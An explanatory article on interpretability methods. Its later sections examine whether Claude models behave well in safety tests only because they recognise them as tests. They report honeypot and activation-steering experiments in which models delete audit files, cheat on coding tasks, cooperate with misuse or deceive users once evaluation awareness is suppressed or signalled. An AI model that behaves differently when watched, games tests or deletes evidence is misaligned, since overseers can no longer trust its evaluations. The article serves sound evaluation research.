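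Holding x1, x2 and x3 at 1 guarantees this output, because three inputs are on and x4 makes no difference. If any one of the three can vary with the rest of the input fixed, the output can become 1. Every set that guarantees the output must therefore include x1, x2 and x3, so {x1, x2, x3} is the only abductive explanation and x4 is irrelevant by this definition.

### The largest score for the irrelevant feature

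Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a classifier, we start with all the features random and fix them at their actual values one at a time, in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when its turn comes. If φ(S) is the average output with the features in S fixed and the others random, and n is the number of features, then feature i gets

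Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The factorials give the probability that exactly the features in S come before i.

For x4 in the example, the change depends only on how many of the other three features come first.

| Other features already fixed | Average output before fixing x4 | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
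| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is equally likely, so the Shapley value of x4 is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four values must add up to the actual output minus the average output, which is 0 − 3/16, so each of the other three features has the value −23/192, or about −0.12. The irrelevant feature, x4, has the largest value, whether or not we ignore the signs.

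Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features above two or three, depending on the kind of error, they can construct a classifier whose Shapley values are misleading about which features are relevant. They also compare exact Shapley values with the results of SHAP, a popular tool that approximates them, and find that the two almost never rank the features in the same order.

But the score that x4 gets is reasonable in one sense. If we change x1 to 0, the output becomes 1, and changing x4 to 0 as well brings it back to 0. So x4 affects the classifier even near this input, and it isn't strongly irrelevant. Its Shapley value is positive because setting x4 to 1 makes an output of 1 more likely on average. The logical definition depends on whether fixing x4 ever helps guarantee the output of 0, and it doesn't. The example shows that we can't substitute one measure for the other,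 but it doesn't show that Shapley values are useless.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score that agrees with the logical definition. It is based on a list of all the abductive explanations, and is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. They expect it to be hard to calculate for complex models.

We could also keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output φ(S) with 1 if fixing S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the prediction is guaranteed once x1, x2 and x3 are all fixed. Each of the three is equally likely to be fixed last, so each gets 1/3, and x4 gets 0. For any classifier, this score is 0 for exactly the features in no abductive explanation, because those are the features that never complete a guarantee. But calculating the score exactly also requires knowing which sets guarantee the prediction, and that is difficult to determine.

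### Many circuits for one behavior

If a network has only one sufficient circuit, a part outside it is in no minimal sufficient set. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether we can expect a network to have only one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs, tried every possible circuit, and found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly.

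They also tried to interpret each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates, and found an average of about 536 matchings per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activations. So even someone who had found the right neurons could explain what those neurons computed in many different ways.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but none of the networks had only one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 sufficient circuits in the last few layers alone.

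These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they include circuits with unnecessary parts. The six-part network has 16 sufficient circuits but only five minimal ones, and eight of the 16 are just the other eight with v6 added. Still, the five minimal circuits differ in which of v1 to v5 they include. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since a circuit with one more neuron could be just as good an explanation.

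They also ask whether having many explanations matters. It may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the model, because any circuit that does this is good enough. It matters more for a claim that a part is irrelevant, because a part left out of one circuit may be essential to another that works equally well.

### One circuit for a whole task

In language models, researchers usually can't list all the sufficient circuits, so they rank components by an attribution score and keep the top few. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits found this way are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, science questions and the indirect-object task.

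For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components they kept for at least half of the examples. They did this with EAP-IG and RelP, two of the scores described earlier, and at two levels of detail.

Consistency is the share of a single example's circuit that the task circuit covers. Specificity was measured by comparing the accuracy lost when a task's own circuit was zeroed with the accuracy lost when the other tasks' circuits were zeroed instead.

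| Components | Score | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. Even if one of these layers is in the circuit for addition, the model isn't necessarily using its ability to add whenever the layer matters.

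The neuron circuits are much more specific, but they cover very little of what the method selects on any one example. A neuron can therefore be missing from the circuit for addition and still be important for a particular sum.

Keeping a fixed 10% also means that a component can be left out just because others scored higher. Being in the circuit doesn't prove that a component is important either. When Li and Subramani ablated the neurons in the indirect-object circuit, the models' accuracy on that task didn't change.

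Changing the scoring method can also change the list of left-out components more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLP layers, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

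## Testing whether Claude behaves well because it recognizes a test

Before releasing a model, developers give it chances to misbehave and record what it does. Many of these tests are honeypots, staged situations in which the model could, for example, delete evidence against itself and apparently get away with it. If the model refuses, it may do so because it would refuse anywhere or because it recognized the test. Real users aren't running a test, so the refusal is reassuring only if the model would have refused without that recognition. Developers therefore need to know whether the recognition was irrelevant to the refusal, which nobody can check by listing circuits.

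The claim is that the model's good conduct in safety tests doesn't depend on its recognizing them as tests. This is a but-for claim about a capability, meaning that if we removed the model's ability to recognize tests and changed nothing else, its conduct should stay the same. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to suppress it inside several of them.

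### Why reading the model's reasoning isn't enough

Claude usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, so one check is to count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Anthropic found such mentions significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. But the count doesn't show whether a model that mentions a test would have refused anyway, and it may miss cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, raises the second problem, and its author thinks Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness as a result.

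There is some evidence that Claude can recognize a test without writing that it has. The *System Card* (2026), the testing report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a study using an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. Researchers applied it just before each of the model's replies in simulated conversations, excluding scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. They found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. In most of the 7.6%, the model hadn't written anything about a test.

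In one of these conversations, a user of an imaginary darknet shop tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation." The researchers also applied the verbalizer to 465 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, and it detected unwritten awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 replies. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately. However, ordinary coding has much lower stakes than the uranium conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes use. The results of a second detection method agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

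Even a perfect readout of whether the model recognized a test wouldn't show that the recognition affected its behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes cases in which the model complied even though the readouts suggest it recognized a test of whether it would refuse. So recognizing a test isn't always enough to produce good behavior. To find out whether the recognition is necessary for good behavior, researchers have to intervene on it.

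### Suppressing "this is a test"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains the most detailed account of such an experiment. The researchers first found, in two ways, directions in activation space that might represent evaluation awareness.

Four directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario." Another pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations on the two prompts, the direction is

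v = a⁺ − a⁻.

The other ten were interpretable features of the kind described earlier, found by a network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Four of them had become more active on misalignment tests during training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content," "fictional content and entities," "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety." The researchers found the other six by more ad hoc methods, such as checking which features were active when the model wrote about being tested.

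To inhibit a direction, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations at every token:

h′ = h − s · v,

where h is the original activation vector and s is the strength. Too small a strength has no visible effect, and too large a strength makes the model incoherent. The researchers adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest observable effects without much incoherence, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

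They then scored two things on each test: whether the model wrote about being tested, and whether it did something misaligned, such as deleting audit files. As a control, they repeated the experiment with ten random SAE features of the same size as the chosen ones. These are the results for three sets of tests:

| Test | Mentioned being tested, normally | Misaligned, normally | Misaligned, with a direction inhibited |
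|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every chosen direction made the model mention tests less often, but only some increased misconduct. The random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and never caused misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without any intervention. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good conduct depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model had also improved in other ways.

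In an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, inhibiting almost any of the directions stopped the model from mentioning tests and increased misconduct more than in the final model, in some cases past Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. The researchers also ran 50 longer simulated conversations with another AI model acting as the auditor. Several directions also increased misconduct there when inhibited, mostly by making the model go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, but it didn't begin to pursue harmful goals of its own.

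### What happened in later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to Tim Hua's *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Inhibition again reduced mentions of testing, but this time it had little effect on misconduct. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled honeypots and had trained the model on ordinary chats in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. Hua tentatively guesses that this model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to do the right thing.

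For Mythos Preview, the researchers used three new directions. The first contrasted prompts in which an agent recognizes a test with prompts in which it doesn't. The second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones. The third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. An automated pipeline generated the prompts.

This time they inhibited each direction in every layer at once, at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 would match the average size of the activations in the middle layer. At higher strengths, the model began to produce strange outputs. Their control directions came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. For testing directions that come from contrasting prompts, these are better controls than random features because they are made the same way and differ only in meaning.

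Inhibition reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behavior. Cooperation with human misuse rose the most. Cooperation with harmful operator instructions and deception of users rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The overall rate of misaligned behavior stayed below the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, so they don't directly measure the final model.

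According to the technology site allthings.how, inhibition increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic said the result needed more work and hadn't fully resolved it before release. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment assessment to review, its comments included a warning about open questions in the evaluation-awareness results.

The white-box section of the September 2026 card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports what internal readouts suggest, but it includes no inhibition experiment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the forum user cheema, makes a similar complaint about the next release. It quotes Anthropic's finding that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the readouts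 connect the awareness to a concrete choice. But the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

This criticism seems right. A judge model can classify a choice in a transcript as shaped by awareness, but that is an interpretation of one run and doesn't show what the model would have done without that awareness. The 43% makes an inhibition experiment more valuable because it indicates how much test behavior awareness could be affecting.

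### If inhibition changes nothing

The simplest explanation of a null result is that evaluation awareness made no difference, but the researchers may also have suppressed the wrong directions or only some of the right ones. Telling a model it's in a test may not produce the same internal state as showing it company emails that look fake. In a discussion of the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, one commenter suggested turning real user queries into artificial tests while changing as little else as possible. Hua thought this was reasonable, but guessed that the open-weight models of the time couldn't tell the tests from the real queries.

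Hua criticized the Opus 4.5 experiment because Anthropic inhibited only the middle layer and some mentions of testing remained. Hua would have tried several layers and looked for settings that reduced the mentions to zero. A commenter replied that this might not help, because the intervention could make the model less willing to say controversial things or less aware of its own motives, so that it stopped mentioning tests but still recognized them. Hua answered that the model's stated and unstated awareness of tests should decrease together, especially when the inhibited directions come from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model talking about tests.

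The commenter's objection is stronger for a null result than for a positive one. If misconduct rises, the intervention must have affected something the conduct depends on. If the only change is that the model stops writing about tests, the intervention may have affected only the writing.

Another part of the model might also compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Suppose the model refuses if it recognizes a test or if it cares about the harm, and both are true. Suppressing the recognition leaves the refusal in place. This result correctly answers the developer's question, because the concern about harm would also be present in real use. But if the refusal persists because a second representation of "this is a test" takes over, the result is misleading, because neither representation would be active in real use. A but-for test is therefore suitable for this claim as long as it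 removes every representation of "this is a test".

General damage to the model can also hide an effect. Misconduct in these tests can require a model to read many emails, notice an opportunity and carry out several steps. A weakened model might fail to misbehave because it can't manage the task. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one forum user gives this as a reason not to put much weight on good behavior from an ablated model. Another replies that experimenters could choose control directions that harm performance by the same amount and see whether suppressing awareness has any further effect.

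### If inhibition makes the model misbehave

A large effect is easier to notice but not much easier to interpret. It may mean that the good conduct depended on recognizing the test, but the model needn't have been plotting to look good. Anthropic points out that recognizing a test could remind a model of its ethical principles. The difference hardly matters for predicting behavior in real use, where there would be no test to recognize.

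The direction v might also represent more than evaluation awareness. If it is partly "this is a test" and partly "behave ethically," subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behavior and the features don't seem to represent ethics. But one of the two most effective features in the longer conversations represents "fake or suspicious content," and suppressing it could make the model less suspicious in general. The model might then be easier to talk into something harmful, whether or not it thinks it's in a test.

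Subtraction can also go too far, as zeroing could with a true-or-false neuron, and give the model a stronger "not a test" signal than it would get in any ordinary conversation. Its behavior would then be a poor guide to how it acts in real use.

One of the Sonnet 4.5 transcripts shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The model plays an assistant at a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and it could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Normally it refuses, without mentioning a test. When the testing-versus-conversation direction is inhibited, it does its routine work and then deletes the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that the model's unwritten awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the altered model also doesn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when it misbehaves. Anthropic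 suggests that it may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that the intervention weakened its reasoning.

The random features are meant to rule out this kind of damage, but leave two gaps. Anthropic matched their size to that of the chosen SAE features, not to the four directions from contrasting prompts, and the file-deletion transcript comes from one of those four. There were also only ten random features, so even if all ten were harmless, as many as 26% of such features could cause some misconduct on these prompts, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty would be a problem if only the worst result mattered, but it is less worrying when several of the chosen directions have an effect.

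Anthropic also checked whether the features predict behavior without intervention. Researchers took ten samples from the earlier snapshot on each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the awareness features distinguished good from bad conduct slightly better than chance. This check is useful because it doesn't push the model into an unusual state, but the evidence is weak, and Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation.

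### Changing the prompt instead

Researchers can avoid damaging the model's internals by changing its input instead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice added one line to a coding honeypot, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

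This is fairly strong evidence that being told about a test can change Fable 5.2's behavior, although peralice calls the work very tentative and used the added line in only one environment. The line might also work as a hint to behave well. Because the line adds awareness instead of removing it, a null result is also ambiguous. Being in a test may not affect Fable 5.1's behavior, or the model may have already recognized the honeypot without the line.

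Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a null result of this kind at OpenAI. They compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, whose direction reversed if the stated objective was wrong.

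So the idea "this is a test" may have very different effects from the idea "this is a test of whether I respect warnings." An experiment that suppresses only the general idea could miss the effects of the specific one. The finding also shows that evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is, since a model that guesses the wrong objective may look worse.

### What a null result needs

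A null result is informative only if the experiment would have detected an effect had there been one. The most direct way to show this is with a positive control, a case where we know that the conduct depends on evaluation awareness. *Thoughts on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's evaluation awareness steering experiments* (2025) mentions several suitable models, which Hua and colleagues had trained to act differently in evaluations and in deployment. They then used steering to make the models show their deployment behavior on prompts that normally triggered the evaluation behavior.

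If the same procedure worked on a specially trained copy of Claude, a null result on the ordinary Claude would be much stronger evidence. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a dependence that developers train in deliberately may be simpler and easier to suppress than one that arises on its own. The earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 provides a weaker check. Inhibition increased its misconduct more than the final model's, so the method could detect an effect in a closely related model.

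An experiment also needs random-direction controls, whether its result is null or positive. If random directions of the same size change the model's behavior and the awareness directions don't, the intervention was strong enough to affect behavior, and the null result is evidence about the awareness directions in particular. If neither changes anything, the intervention may have been too weak. Tuning the strength for the largest visible effect, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, makes a null result more convincing but tends to exaggerate a positive one.

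The researchers should decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter. A change in 1% of outcomes might be acceptable for a chatbot that answers homework questions but not for an agent that manages a company's servers. They can then calculate an upper bound on the effect and check whether it falls below that limit.

Suppose we run 300 independent trials, each with and without inhibition, and the outcome never changes. If the true rate of changed outcomes is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

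(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

So the result is compatible with a change in up to about 1% of outcomes. A quick approximation for n trials is 3/n.

| Trials with no changed outcome | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By this calculation, finding no effect on any of the 50 sabotage prompts could not have ruled out an effect that occurs in 5% of cases. With 100 prompts, an effect that occurs in 1% of cases would be missed 37% of the time.

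The bound assumes the trials are independent. Ten samples from each of 30 prompts make 300 runs, but if the result depends almost entirely on the prompt, they are closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%. The bound also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

Counting changed outcomes is better than comparing the two overall rates, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Anthropic sampled at temperature 0 on the honeypots, so researchers can count the changes prompt by prompt. At higher temperatures, some outcomes would change by chance, and researchers would need repeated runs without inhibition to measure how often.

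### From a direction to a capability

Suppose a developer does all this and finds nothing. There are three statements the developer might make, and they are easy to confuse.

The verbalizer's result for 83.0% of Mythos Preview's replies is evidence that the representation was inactive in the normal run, as long as we trust the tool to notice evaluation awareness when it's there. But an inactive representation can still matter, just as a silent neuron can, for example if a model behaves badly unless it detects a test.

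If suppressing a model's representation of being tested doesn't change its behavior, that result applies only to the directions, strength and prompts used. The representation may have been highly active, or there may have been nothing to suppress. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test on only 10% of the financial-crimes prompts, so its null result there may partly reflect a lack of awareness that it was being tested.

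The claim that the capability was not involved covers every way the model might have recognized the test, including ways nobody has found. To support it, the developer needs evidence that the intervention removed the capability itself. Showing that the model mentions testing less often isn't enough, for the reason Hua's commenter gave.

A more direct check would be to ask the altered model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. If it still sorts them well, it can still recognize tests, and we learn little from its unchanged conduct. If its accuracy falls to chance but it can still sort transcripts by, say, topic or tone, the intervention probably removed something specific to recognizing tests. Unchanged conduct would then be good evidence that recognizing tests wasn't necessary on those prompts. The check isn't conclusive, because a model might recognize a test while working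 but be unable to report it when asked.
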